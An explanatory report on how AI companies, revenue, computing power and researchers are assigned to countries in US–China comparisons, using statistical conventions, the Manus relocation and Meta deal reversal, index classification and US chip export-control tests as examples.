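# How AI firms, revenue, computing power and researchers are assigned to countries in US–China comparisons

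## Six rules for assigning AI activity to a country

Comparisons of the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI) usually add up each side's companies, revenue, specialised chips or researchers. This requires deciding which country each item belongs to. The decision is easy for a company that hires, sells and computes at home, but much of the AI industry operates across borders. Startups move their head offices (Manus, an AI-agent company that began in China, moved to Singapore), American firms build data centers in the Gulf, and Chinese firms rent chips in Malaysia. The same company, sale or chip can therefore correctly count as American, Chinese or neither, depending on the rule used.

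A single publication may use several rules within a few pages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics, credits the United States with 50 notable AI models in 2025 and China with 30. It assigns a model to every country that hosts the institution of at least one of the model's authors. The same chapter assigns data centers by location, counting 5,427 in the United States, and traces almost every leading AI chip to one manufacturer in Taiwan.

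### What each rule is good for

The *location rule* assigns an activity to the country where it physically takes place or where its equipment is located. Under this rule, a data center in Malaysia is Malaysian even if an American company owns all the equipment in it. The rule suits questions about jobs, electricity demand, taxes on wages or property, and which government can inspect the site.

The *incorporation rule* assigns a company to the country of its legal registration. That country's company law governs the shareholders' rights, and registration often affects where the company owes tax. The rule is a weak guide to where a company's people and equipment are, because a company can be registered in a country where it has no staff.

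The *headquarters rule* assigns a company, and what it owns or earns, to the country of its head office. Managers there decide what to build and whom to serve, so the rule fits questions about who runs the company day to day.

The *ownership rule* assigns a company or asset to the country of its ultimate owner. Where companies own other companies, the chain of ownership leads to the *ultimate parent*, the company at the top. Profits flow up this chain, and the people at the top can usually replace the managers below. The headquarters and ownership rules give the same country for most large firms, but they give different answers when the founders or main investors live outside the country where the firm is headquartered.

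The *use rule* assigns computing power or a service to the country of the company or customer that uses it. It suits questions about who gets the capability, because a laboratory that trains a model on rented chips ends up with the model no matter who owns the chips.

The *origin rule* assigns a company to the country where it was founded, a technology to the country where it was developed, and a person to the country where they were born or educated. A company's place of founding stays the same even if its registration, head office and shareholders change. The rule is therefore useful for tracing where talent and know-how came from, but it is a poor guide to who controls them now.

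### Two sets of books in official statistics

Statisticians met this problem long before AI, and they settled on keeping two sets of books.

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year, belongs to the first and rests on *residence*. A paper by the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2002) cites the guideline then in force, under which a unit is resident in a country when it has "a center of economic interest" there. A unit's premises, production, registration and control may be in different countries, but it has only one residence. The United Nations' *Globalization*, a draft chapter for the 2025 edition of the international standard on national accounts, treats each of a multinational's foreign affiliates as a resident of the economy where it operates. An American cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore adds to Malaysian GDP.

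The residence rule is close to the location rule but not identical. The IMF's balance of payments manual defines an economic territory by legal jurisdiction as well as physical location, so a corporation created under a country's law is part of that country's economy. A shell company in the Cayman Islands can count as a Cayman resident even if it has no staff there. According to the United Nations chapter, if a software company transfers its original programs to a low-tax economy and routes its global sales through it, that economy shows high value added and very little employment. A trained AI model is also software, and a company can transfer legal ownership of it in the same way.

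The second set of accounts includes companies' activity abroad. According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Activities of U.S. Multinational Enterprises, 2023* (2025), American multinationals produced $6.9 trillion of value added worldwide in 2023. Parent companies in the United States produced $5.3 trillion of this, which counts toward American GDP. The other $1.6 trillion came from majority-owned affiliates abroad and is not part of American GDP. Counting only domestic activity therefore leaves out about 23 percent of these companies' value added. It leaves out a smaller share of their research and development spending, about 15 percent ($81.7 billion of $558.3 billion).

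The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis classes a foreign business as majority-owned when American parents together hold more than 50 percent of it. These figures then include all of the affiliate's operations, even if the American stake is only 51 percent.

The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that foreign-owned companies in the United States produced $1.46 trillion of value added in 2023. Counting American output by ownership instead of location would remove that amount and add the $1.6 trillion that US-owned firms produced abroad. More than $3 trillion would be reassigned, but the American total would rise by less than $0.2 trillion. (The two series overlap a little, since a US parent may itself have a foreign owner.) In a narrower field such as AI, the additions and subtractions may not cancel so closely.

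Gross national income, a close relative of GDP, falls between the two sets of accounts. It excludes foreign investors' profits and adds what residents earn abroad. It counts a foreign-owned plant's wages in the host country and its profits in the owner's country. This makes it a better official measure of who profits than GDP is.

Finance has the most developed version of the second set. In *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics* (2024), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (a bank owned by central banks), McGuire, von Peter and Zhu contrast the residence view with a *nationality* view. The nationality view groups a firm's balance sheet with those of all the affiliates it controls and usually assigns the total to the country of the head office, as the headquarters rule does. Financial centres such as Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands then look much smaller,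 because most of the business booked there belongs to groups run from elsewhere. McGuire and colleagues recommend the residence view for seeing where money goes and how it relates to activity in a country, and the nationality view for seeing who makes the decisions.

The difference is especially large for China. A later article in the same series, *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics* (2026), reports that affiliates outside their parents' home countries had issued almost $11 trillion of the $33 trillion in international bonds outstanding in late 2025. Chinese non-financial companies issue about as much through offshore affiliates as non-financial companies from all other emerging economies combined, largely through the British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands. In banking, more than 40 percent of the cross-border bank credit to borrowers in mainland China comes from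 Chinese banks' offices in financial centres outside the mainland, mainly Hong Kong. Statistics based on residence count this as foreign lending to China, while those based on nationality count it as Chinese banks lending at home.

Assigning a firm with an offshore holding company to a country requires tracing who owns it. *Redrawing the Map of Global Capital Flows* (Coppola, Maggiori, Neiman and colleagues, 2021) does this by linking the issuers of securities to their ultimate parents. For example, when Europeans hold bonds issued by a Cayman subsidiary of Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, most official statistics record the holdings as investments in the Cayman financial sector. The paper reclassifies them as investments in Brazil. AI companies with Cayman holding companies need the same treatment, and its accuracy depends on the ownership records.

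### The share formula

All of these counts have the same arithmetic. Let *x* be the size of an item *i* (dollars of revenue, number of chips, or simply 1 for a company), and let *w* be the weight that a rule gives country *c* for that item. The country's share is

$$S_c=\frac{\sum_i w_{ic}\,x_i}{\sum_i x_i},\qquad \sum_c w_{ic}=1\ \text{for every item } i.$$

A country's share is calculated by multiplying each item's size by the country's weight for that item, adding up the results, and dividing by the total size of all items. Most rules use weights of 1 and 0, so one country gets the whole item. Weights can also be fractions, so a company with 60 percent Chinese and 40 percent American ownership could count as 0.6 for China and 0.4 for the United States.

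Each item's weights sum to one, so changing the rule moves items between countries' columns without changing the total. The effect on the gap between two countries depends on where the item goes. If an item worth 10 moves from the Chinese column to the American one, the US–China gap changes by 20, because China loses 10 and the US gains 10. If it moves to Singapore's column instead, the gap changes by only 10.

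Two common practices, double counting and omitting items, break the condition. As Stanford HAI acknowledges in a footnote, a model whose authors work in several countries can count once for each, so its weights sum to two or more and the national figures can add up to more models than exist. Giving each country a weight of one half would fix this for a model with two countries. A table with only an American and a Chinese column has no place for a company assigned to Singapore, and leaving the company out shrinks the denominator and raises both percentages. Adding a column for other countries and another for items that the rule cannot place keeps the total complete.

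### One company under six rules

A hypothetical company is registered in the Cayman Islands and run from Singapore, where its staff work. Two founders, who started it in Beijing and still live there, own 60 percent, and American investors own the rest. The company sells $100 million of AI services a year, all to customers in the United States. It rents 10,000 Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center from an American cloud company, which owns the chips directly.

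In the table, sales follow the company that makes them and chips follow the company that owns them, unless the rule itself directs otherwise.

| Rule | The company | $100 million of sales | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Singapore | **No answer**: staff in Singapore, chips in Malaysia | Malaysia |
| Incorporation | Cayman Islands | Cayman Islands | United States |
| Headquarters | Singapore | Singapore | United States |
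| Ownership | China | China | United States |
| Use | **No answer**: the rule covers computing power and services, not companies | United States | **No answer**: depends on who counts as the user, and on that user's country |
| Origin | China | China | United States |

The sales column varies the most, with four different countries in five filled cells. The use rule would match trade statistics here. The IMF's *Data by Partner Economy*, part of its draft for a new balance of payments manual, defines the partner country in a transaction as the one where the other party resides. The $100 million would therefore count as sales to the United States, but not as American revenue in the sense an investor would mean. A reader who sees "US AI revenue" in a chart has to find out which of the two the compiler meant.

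The location rule cannot assign the sales to a single country because the people and machines that produce the AI service are in different countries. An analyst could split the $100 million between Singapore and Malaysia in proportion to the value added in each, but that requires cost figures that private companies seldom publish.

Consider a $1 billion market in which the company accounts for $100 million, and every rule assigns $600 million of the rest to the United States and $300 million to China. The ownership and origin rules then give the United States 60 percent of the market and China 40, a lead of 20 points. The incorporation and headquarters rules assign the company's $100 million to a third country, so the split is 60 to 30 and the lead is 30 points. Under the use rule, the split is 70 to 30, a lead of 40 points. The choice of rule for one company with a tenth of the market can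 therefore double the American lead. If the ownership rule uses fractional weights, $60 million goes to China and $40 million to the United States because of the company's American investors, for a split of 64 to 36.

The chips count as American under four of the rules and as Malaysian under the location rule. They would also count as Malaysian under the incorporation rule if a Malaysian subsidiary of the cloud company held title. No single rule makes them Chinese. To count them as Chinese, an analyst has to apply the use rule, which assigns the chips to the company that rents them, and then the ownership or origin rule, which makes that company Chinese. If the second rule is headquarters instead, the chips count as Singaporean.

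Even the first of those steps is open to dispute. American customers have a fair claim to be the users of the 10,000 chips when the chips answer their requests, and so does the company renting them when it trains its next model on them overnight. A record of who signed the rental contract doesn't distinguish between these uses. Telling them apart would take hour-by-hour data on what the chips were doing, which the cloud company may have but a compiler of national totals almost never does.

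## Startups that move from China to Singapore

A startup that leaves China changes country under some of the six rules and stays Chinese under others. The rules that reclassify it can do so at different times, because a move involves several steps that may be spread over years.

### What a move consists of

Founders usually start by registering a company outside China, often a Cayman Islands holding company that owns an operating company in Singapore. New investors then buy shares in the offshore company instead of the Chinese one. This changes the startup's country only under the incorporation rule. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, calls this arrangement a common pattern in China's technology sector. The offshore company gives founders access to foreign capital and looser rules on data and exports, and they can still hire Chinese engineers and sell in China.

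A startup whose chief executive and senior managers move from China to Singapore becomes Singaporean under the headquarters rule, even if most of its engineers still work in Beijing. It stays largely Chinese under the location rule until those engineers also move or lose their jobs, and closing its Chinese offices completes that change. If it also stops serving customers in China, it has no Chinese sales to count under the use rule.

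New investors affect how a startup is classified only under the ownership rule, and one funding round is rarely enough to change the result. Investors who put $75 million into a startup valued at $500 million receive 13 to 15 percent of it, depending on whether the valuation includes the new money. If the founders and earlier investors are Chinese, the company still counts as Chinese under a majority test. In practice, this classification changes when a foreign company buys the whole startup.

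None of these steps affects the origin rule, and the best-documented relocation so far, that of Manus, turned on this point.

### Manus from its founding to the end of 2026

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, such as market research or building a website, with little human help. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, does not train its own underlying model. The agent runs on Western language models (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*).

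Manus's founder, Xiao Hong, started an earlier software company in Wuhan around 2015. He and his team set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022, and its engineers built the early version of Manus, according to a chronology published by Chambers, a legal publisher. Xiao still held 28 percent of the Beijing company in early 2025. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., was set up around 2023, before Manus was released. Crellin writes that the parent company re-incorporated in Singapore at the time of the 2025 move. The two accounts may be compatible, because *Manus恢复“单身”身价再涨，但战场已“大变天* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 雷达财经, reports that the Singapore company became the operating entity when the head office moved. A Cayman holding company may sit above both companies, but Chambers could not verify this.

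Manus launched by invitation on 6 March 2025 and spread quickly. In April the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment at a reported valuation of about $500 million, and a Benchmark partner joined the board. The internet group Tencent and two Chinese venture funds, ZhenFund and HSG, also invested. American rules restricting investment in some Chinese AI companies had taken effect in January, and the US Treasury raised questions about the deal. According to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn't over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026), the company left for Singapore almost immediately afterwards, reportedly with Beijing's approval.

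Manus closed its Chinese offices in July 2025. According to Sacra's *Manus at $90M/year*, these were in Beijing and Wuhan, and the company also laid off local staff, moved its founders and head office to Singapore, and registered an American entity. The Treasury's questions were probably not the only motive. Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, points out that a Singaporean company could have more easily obtained the advanced Nvidia chips that US export controls keep from Chinese firms.

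By 17 December 2025, Manus appeared to have completed its move. It reported 105 staff, all in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and revenue running at more than $125 million a year. On 29 December it announced that it was joining the American company Meta and would keep operating from Singapore. The companies never disclosed a price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" and that Manus would end its services and operations in China.

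On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the purchase complied with the country's rules on export controls, technology transfer, outbound investment, cross-border data and acquisitions. In March, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had advised two Manus executives not to leave China. The *Financial Times* described this as a ban on leaving. The ministry said in April that it was not aware of the matter.

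On 27 April 2026, the office that runs China's security review of foreign investment prohibited the acquisition of Manus and told the parties to revoke it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). By then, Gordon notes, Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team and the sellers had reportedly received their money.

Undoing the deal took about four months. By June, Meta had put up a data firewall between the two companies, and the founders were seeking $1 billion towards a buyback, as Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. Earlier investors, including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, then bought the company back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Benchmark did not take part, and Tencent acquired Benchmark's former stake.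 In *A Note to Our Users* (2026), Manus told some customers to back up their work because regulatory requirements obliged it to delete data they had generated since the day of the Meta deal. Manus resumed independent operations under its founding team on 1 September, as TechNode reported in *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

Manus has since moved partway back towards China. On 8 October it announced more than $500 million in new funding, led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, at a reported valuation of $4 billion, about double Meta's reported offer, according to Deutscher (2026) in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*. According to 凤凰网科技 (2026) in *一天收到上千份简历，融资5亿美元，Manus北京大举招人*, the company advertised 17 jobs the same day, all in Beijing, and is preparing a product for the Chinese market.

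Manus may also move its legal structure back to China. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) repeats a June report that the company was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which would make a Hong Kong listing possible, though a source told the outlet that the listing process would not begin before 2027. On 30 November Xiao registered a new Beijing software company that he wholly owns, according to 东方财富网's *Manus创始人在北京成立蝴蝶新生科技公司* (2026). Its registered capital is only 1,000 yuan, so it may have little or no business yet.

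### Beijing's claim on companies that began in China

The deal had an American buyer and a Singaporean target. The published order did not explain why it treated the deal as foreign investment in China, so commentators have had to infer the reasons.

Chambers explains most carefully how Chinese law could apply to Meta's purchase of Manus. The argument starts with activity in China, where the team formed and the early research and development took place. It then turns to the wording of the order, which concerns the foreign acquisition of the Manus "project", not of shares in a Singaporean company. This suggests that officials saw one continuing technology project, with the same product and much the same people, that passed from a Beijing company to a Singapore one and then to Meta. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment made in the country "directly or indirectly", so if the project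 was still partly Chinese, Meta's purchase of the Singapore company was an indirect investment covered by the law.

Security review applies when a foreign investor gains actual control of a business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet services. According to Zhou, an investor has control if it holds more than 50 percent of the company, or a smaller stake that lets it materially influence the company's decisions, personnel, finances or technology. Meta was buying the whole company, so the deal clearly met this test.

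A company founded in Beijing stays within Chinese regulators' reach for as long as enough of its technology, people or data remains connected to China. Zhou calls this principle substance over form. *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge* (Kam, 2026) particularly emphasizes talent, arguing that a sale that moves founders and engineers into Meta's teams transfers technology even if no one exports a file, because their know-how goes with them.

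It is unclear how much connection to China is enough to bring a relocated startup under Chinese security review, and Chambers concedes that the boundary is blurred. By December 2025 Manus listed no staff in China and was preparing to end its remaining services there. Its only clear remaining connections were the founders' nationality, the old Beijing company and the history of the product. If those are enough, China could review almost any AI startup that has moved abroad. The investigators may have found other connections, such as code or patents still belonging to the Beijing company, but the order doesn't disclose any, and Chinese law allows no appeal against a security review decision.

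Meta replied that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law". The public record supports this on some points. The commerce ministry said its assessment would include technology exports, but it never announced a finding that Manus had broken export rules. Chambers checked the entry that seems most relevant in China's catalogue of controlled technologies. It covers speech and AI interface technology only in systems designed specifically for Chinese and the languages of China's minorities. Gordon doubts that Manus was especially strategic and suggests that Beijing may have acted because the company tried so visibly to shed its Chinese identity.

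Another reply accepts that Beijing can intervene but blames the companies for provoking it. Grace Shao, an analyst of Chinese AI, told Semafor that relocation is supposed to be a deliberate operational strategy and "not really intended to be a last minute step". Manus left just after the Treasury's questions and agreed to sell itself to Meta less than six months later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks anyone in the field would have known the risk. On this view, a company can still succeed in Singapore if it moves early, builds a real business abroad and does not sell to Meta.

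The sequence of events mostly supports that view. Beijing reportedly approved Manus's move to Singapore and took no public action on it for five months. The move changed the company's country under the headquarters and location rules, but Beijing stepped in publicly only after Meta bought Manus, which made the company American under the ownership rule. The order therefore restricts whom a relocated founder can sell to much more clearly than it restricts where the founder can work.

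Other companies have nonetheless taken it as a broader warning. Semafor cites a report that Moonshot AI, StepFun and DeepRoute.ai are considering unwinding their overseas holding structures. Kam reports that MicoMind, another Chinese AI startup, distanced itself from US businesses after official warnings. The threat to a sale matters a great deal to investors because venture funds get their money back through sales or stock-market listings. Even if a startup can move, it is worth less to them if it can't be sold to the richest buyers, and some founders will conclude that moving isn't worthwhile.

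### Which country's column Manus belongs in

The table applies the rules to Manus at four points in time and treats it as a separate company even while Meta owned it.

| | Before the move (April 2025) | After the move (mid-December 2025) | Under Meta (from 29 December 2025) | After the unwinding (from September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported valuation | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion (last round) | $2–2.5 billion | $4 billion |
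| Annual revenue rate | No figure; sales just starting | Over $125 million | $400–500 million by June 2026 | No newer figure |
| Location (staff) | Mainly China | Singapore, Tokyo, San Francisco | Singapore, Tokyo, San Francisco | Uncertain; hiring in Beijing |
| Incorporation | Beijing and Singapore companies | Singapore | Singapore | Singapore; Chinese joint venture under discussion |
| Headquarters | China | Singapore | Singapore | Singapore, unless it moves again |
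| Ownership | Probably China | Probably China | United States | Probably China |
| Origin | China | China | China | China |

The table has no row for the use rule because Manus has not published its sales by country. Manus was a global service that charged in dollars and closed its Chinese operations, so it presumably earned most of its money outside China, but this does not show how much came from Americans.

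The ownership row includes the word "probably" because the shareholder list is missing. Caixin calls Benchmark the largest shareholder before the Meta deal and Tencent the largest after the buyback. 雷达财经 calls Tencent only the largest *outside* investor, so the founders may hold more. The size of the earlier funding round supports this narrower description. The whole $75 million round bought at most about 15 percent, so unless Benchmark also bought existing shares, its stake was smaller than the 28 percent Xiao held in the Beijing company. Manus would count as American in 2025 if startups were assigned to the country of their largest outside investor, but probably as Chinese if they were assigned to the country whose shareholders held the majority of the shares.

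Even a full list of a startup's investors would not show everyone who profits from it, because venture funds raise money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families, often in other countries, and seldom name them. Some of the profit from a fund managed in China may therefore go to Americans.

How much Manus's changes of ownership affect a US–China comparison depends on what the analyst counts and which rule assigns it to a country. If Manus's revenue is $450 million, the middle of the June 2026 range, the ownership rule assigned that amount to the United States while Meta owned the company and to China after the buyback. This moved the gap between the two countries by $900 million without any customer changing supplier. The headquarters rule assigned the revenue to Singapore throughout, and the origin rule assigned it to China throughout, so the gap did not change under either.

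Counting a small startup under Singapore instead of China can change a revenue comparison while barely affecting an employment comparison. Manus, for example, has 105 employees, too few to make much difference to any count of AI jobs, but in December 2025 its annual revenue was about $1.2 million per employee.

An acquisition can remove a startup from valuation data. Once Meta owned Manus, the startup's value became a small part of Meta's market value. A list of independent AI startups would have dropped Manus, then restored it after the acquisition was unwound. A comparison of Chinese and American startups would therefore show a Chinese entry disappearing at the end of 2025 and a larger one appearing in late 2026, although the same business operated throughout.

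The country assigned to a startup also depends on the date of the snapshot. Meta bought Manus two days before the end of 2025, so an annual database based on year-end ownership would list Manus as American for 2025, even though Meta had owned it for only two days of that year. Despite the later order to reverse the purchase, the compiler could reasonably keep the entry and add a note, since Meta did own Manus on the snapshot date.

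The buyback also changed who gained from the company's rise in value. The investors paid $2 billion, and within about three months a new round reportedly valued the company at $4 billion. If that figure includes the $500 million of new money, the shares that existed before the round had gained about $1.5 billion. That gain would have gone to Meta's shareholders if Meta had kept the company. Of the six rules, only the ownership rule reflects this difference.

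### Other companies that moved

The best-known earlier case is Shein, an online fashion seller that moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2021, according to Semafor, or 2022, according to Kam. The headquarters rule counts Shein as Singaporean, but it still depends on Chinese suppliers and logistics, and much of the activity behind its sales takes place in China. Temu, another online retailer with a Chinese supply chain, lists Dublin as its principal office. TikTok set up an international headquarters in Singapore, while its parent, ByteDance, kept important operations in China and remained registered in the Cayman Islands.

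None of these moves persuaded regulators that the company had changed nationality. TikTok still faced an American ban, and Shein, which established itself as a Singaporean company while preparing to list in New York, had not listed anywhere by the spring of 2026. American authorities have their own tests for ownership and headquarters, which cover more than a company's stated address.

HeyGen, which makes AI-generated video, is a closer match for Manus than Shein is, because both sell software. Sacra groups HeyGen and Manus as businesses that tried to "de-China" their identity. Moving a software company takes little more than moving its people and accounts, whereas Shein would have to rebuild a network of factories. AI companies can therefore change the country they are assigned to under the location rule much faster than retailers or manufacturers can. Kam, looking at the same difference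 from Beijing's side, argues that an AI firm's sensitive asset is its research capacity, which can leave the country with its engineers.

Company registers are a poor basis for counting startups that have moved from China to Singapore, because they show when and where a company was legally created. By that standard, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd. is a Singaporean firm from around 2023, even though its product began in Beijing. A researcher has to trace founders and earlier companies by hand, and must decide before counting how much Chinese history qualifies a firm as relocated. Two researchers who use different rules will get different totals from the same firms.

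### How an index provider classifies Cayman companies

Financial data providers have dealt with a similar problem for years, because many of China's largest internet companies have a parent registered in the Cayman Islands. Very few investors consider Alibaba a Cayman Islands company. Stock index publishers need a procedure that assigns such companies to the country investors expect, without deciding each case from scratch.

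MSCI, an American firm whose indexes many investment funds use, assigns each company to one country. It first compares the country where the company is incorporated with the country where its shares have their main listing. If the two match, MSCI assigns the company to that country. A company incorporated in the United States and listed in New York is therefore classified as American, even if most of its factories and customers are abroad.

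If a company is incorporated in one country and listed in another, MSCI also considers where its headquarters, assets, revenue and shareholders are, and whether it has other listings. It takes into account the company's history and the country where investors generally think it belongs. Alibaba is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and listed in New York and Hong Kong, so MSCI considers this further evidence. The evidence points to China, because Alibaba began and does most of its business there, and has its head office in Hangzhou.

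Of the six rules, MSCI applies incorporation first and falls back on a mixture of headquarters, location, ownership and origin. It publishes no weights for the fallback, so an outsider can't calculate the result. This hardly matters for Alibaba, because nearly all the evidence points to the same country. It would matter for a company like Manus. If the Singapore company listed in Hong Kong, its headquarters would point to Singapore, its customers to several countries, and its history and founders to China. MSCI would have to make a judgement. One of its criteria is how investors view the company, which would depend partly on how the press described it.

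The joint venture that Manus is reportedly considering would remove most of the doubt about which country to assign it to. A company incorporated in mainland China can list directly in Hong Kong by issuing H-shares, and MSCI treats such companies as Chinese. Withers, a law firm, reports that China's securities regulator is steering domestic companies towards this route and away from listings through offshore holding companies. If the policy lasts, more new listings will be Chinese under both the incorporation rule and the headquarters rule, and fewer will need the fallback.

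A company can be assigned to a country without being in that country's index. MSCI began adding Chinese companies listed in the United States, including Alibaba, to its China index only in November 2015. This changed the index sharply, although the companies had not moved. MSCI also weights companies by the value of the shares that outside investors can buy, which excludes blocks held by founders or governments. A country's share of an index is therefore a poor measure of its share of an industry.

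### How much the Cayman Islands hide

An index provider classifies companies one at a time. *Redrawing the Map of Global Capital Flows*, by Coppola, Maggiori, Neiman and Schreger, aims to correct the investment statistics of whole countries and shows how large the error had become.

Official statistics give only totals by place of issue, so they cannot be used to trace individual securities to an ultimate parent. The economists linked securities to parents by combining several commercial databases, because no single one is complete. They then used the holdings of investment funds, which list individual securities, to calculate what fraction of the funds' Cayman holdings were issued by companies with a Chinese ultimate parent, a Brazilian one and so on.

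The last step applies those fractions to the official totals. Let $H_k$ be the official value of a country's investments in securities issued from place $k$, and let $\omega_{k\to c}$ be the fraction of those securities that belongs to companies from country $c$. The corrected investment in country $c$ is

$$\widetilde H_c=\sum_k \omega_{k\to c}\,H_k .$$

If Americans officially hold $100 billion of Cayman shares, and 60 percent of the funds' Cayman shares are in Chinese companies, the method moves $60 billion from the Cayman entry to the Chinese one. As in the share formula, the total stays the same. The result is an estimate because it assumes that investors outside the funds hold a similar mix. It would be wrong if, for example, hedge funds held a much higher proportion of Chinese shares than ordinary funds do.

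The main result is that rich countries had invested far more in companies from large emerging economies than their official figures showed. The gap was largest for China. American statistics for 2017 understated US investment in Chinese companies by nearly $600 billion, mostly because they counted shares in these companies' Cayman parents as investments in the Cayman Islands.

An analyst cannot classify Alibaba as Chinese by tracing ownership alone. Petrobras's Cayman subsidiary has a Brazilian parent, so the chain of ownership leads to Brazil. But Alibaba's Cayman company is at the top of its own chain, with only shareholders above it, so the analyst has to consider where it is run and where it does business. Classifying companies by "ultimate parent" therefore involves a second, unstated decision, based on the headquarters and location rules, in the cases that matter most for Chinese technology.

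The $600 billion also makes the ownership rule harder to apply. The corrected statistics assign the companies to China but also measure Americans' stakes in them. A comparison that divided companies by ownership share would count part of each company's revenue and value as American. Assigning the whole company to China is reasonable when the question is who runs it, but it overstates China's share of the profits.

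Neither method covers a startup before it sells securities to the public. MSCI classifies listed companies, and the fund holdings contain few private shares. For a private company such as Manus, anyone compiling a comparison has to rely on press reports and whatever registration documents are available. The largest uncertainty is often who owns the shares.

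## Legal tests for what counts as a Chinese company

American law contains written tests for which companies to treat as Chinese, because chip exporters, unlike analysts, cannot leave a private company unclassified when they don't know who owns it. The Commerce Department has a headquarters test for access to chips and an ownership test for affiliates of blacklisted companies. The Treasury has a definition for American investors, and Anthropic, an American AI developer, applies its own test to its customers.

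### The headquarters test for chips

For years a Chinese company could rent abroad a chip that it was not allowed to buy. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). (The bureau shares its initials with the Bank for International Settlements.)

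Since November 2023, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to a company with its head office or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. Some exporters wondered whether this requirement had lapsed when the Trump administration stopped enforcing a broader Biden-era chip rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that it had not.

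The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the same test to rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers any company "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in," Macau or Country Group D:5. That group contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. A supplier sending chips to a data center works through these steps:

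1. Find the head office of each company that will use the computing power. If it is in Macau or a D:5 country, the company is covered.
2. If it is elsewhere, follow the chain of ownership to the ultimate parent and find that company's head office.
3. Add up the computing power that the data center will provide to covered companies. Up to 12 million TPP, the supplier needs no licence under this control.
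4. Leave out "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users.
5. For anything that remains, apply for a licence, which the bureau decides case by case.

The threshold is easier to picture in chips. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989\times16}\approx 758\ \text{chips}$$

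A cluster of about 760 H100s is small by the standards of leading AI developers but still useful. Running at 40 percent of its top speed, it would take about 13 months to perform the $10^{25}$ operations at which the Treasury bans American investment in a Chinese AI model.

A customer can't avoid the limit by splitting one large job between connected sites. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, facilities count together if their networks let them share work as a single whole. Two sites with 700 H100s each therefore exceed the threshold only if they are linked. The rule limits large training runs, in which the chips must exchange data constantly, more than it limits answering users' requests, which separate clusters can do independently. Wiley describes the total as computing power supplied to "an entity"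 and Morrison Foerster describes it as power supplied to "companies", so it is unclear whether several small Chinese customers count together.

The control also applies when a data center takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Centers that were already serving them above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

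A separate part of the rule now requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Exporters are exempt if they file monthly reports and the company receiving the chips has its head office or ultimate parent in the United States (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule therefore contains a test for American companies as well as one for Chinese companies, and read literally, the two tests overlap. The Beijing subsidiary of an American software group meets both because its head office is in China and its ultimate parent is in the United States.

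John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, praised the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for ending a practice that China had used for years. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". It suggests that companies use the comment period, open until 19 January 2027, to challenge the threshold and how sites are added together. Operators that relied on the bureau's earlier opinions have the most to lose if the assertions about earlier rentals stand.

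Others object to how the government made the rule. The bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a rule from the bureau that the bureau did not write itself. The bureau's own defence, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is that the rule only brings remote access into line with existing controls on shipments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.)

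### The 50 percent affiliates rule

The Entity List names foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to sell to. Until September 2025, these restrictions did not cover a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries unless they were also on the list. A listed company could therefore keep buying through a new subsidiary until that subsidiary was listed too.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) automatically extended the restrictions on listed organisations to any foreign company in which they own at least 50 percent, "directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate". It applied the same ownership rule to companies on a list of military users and to some sanctioned parties.

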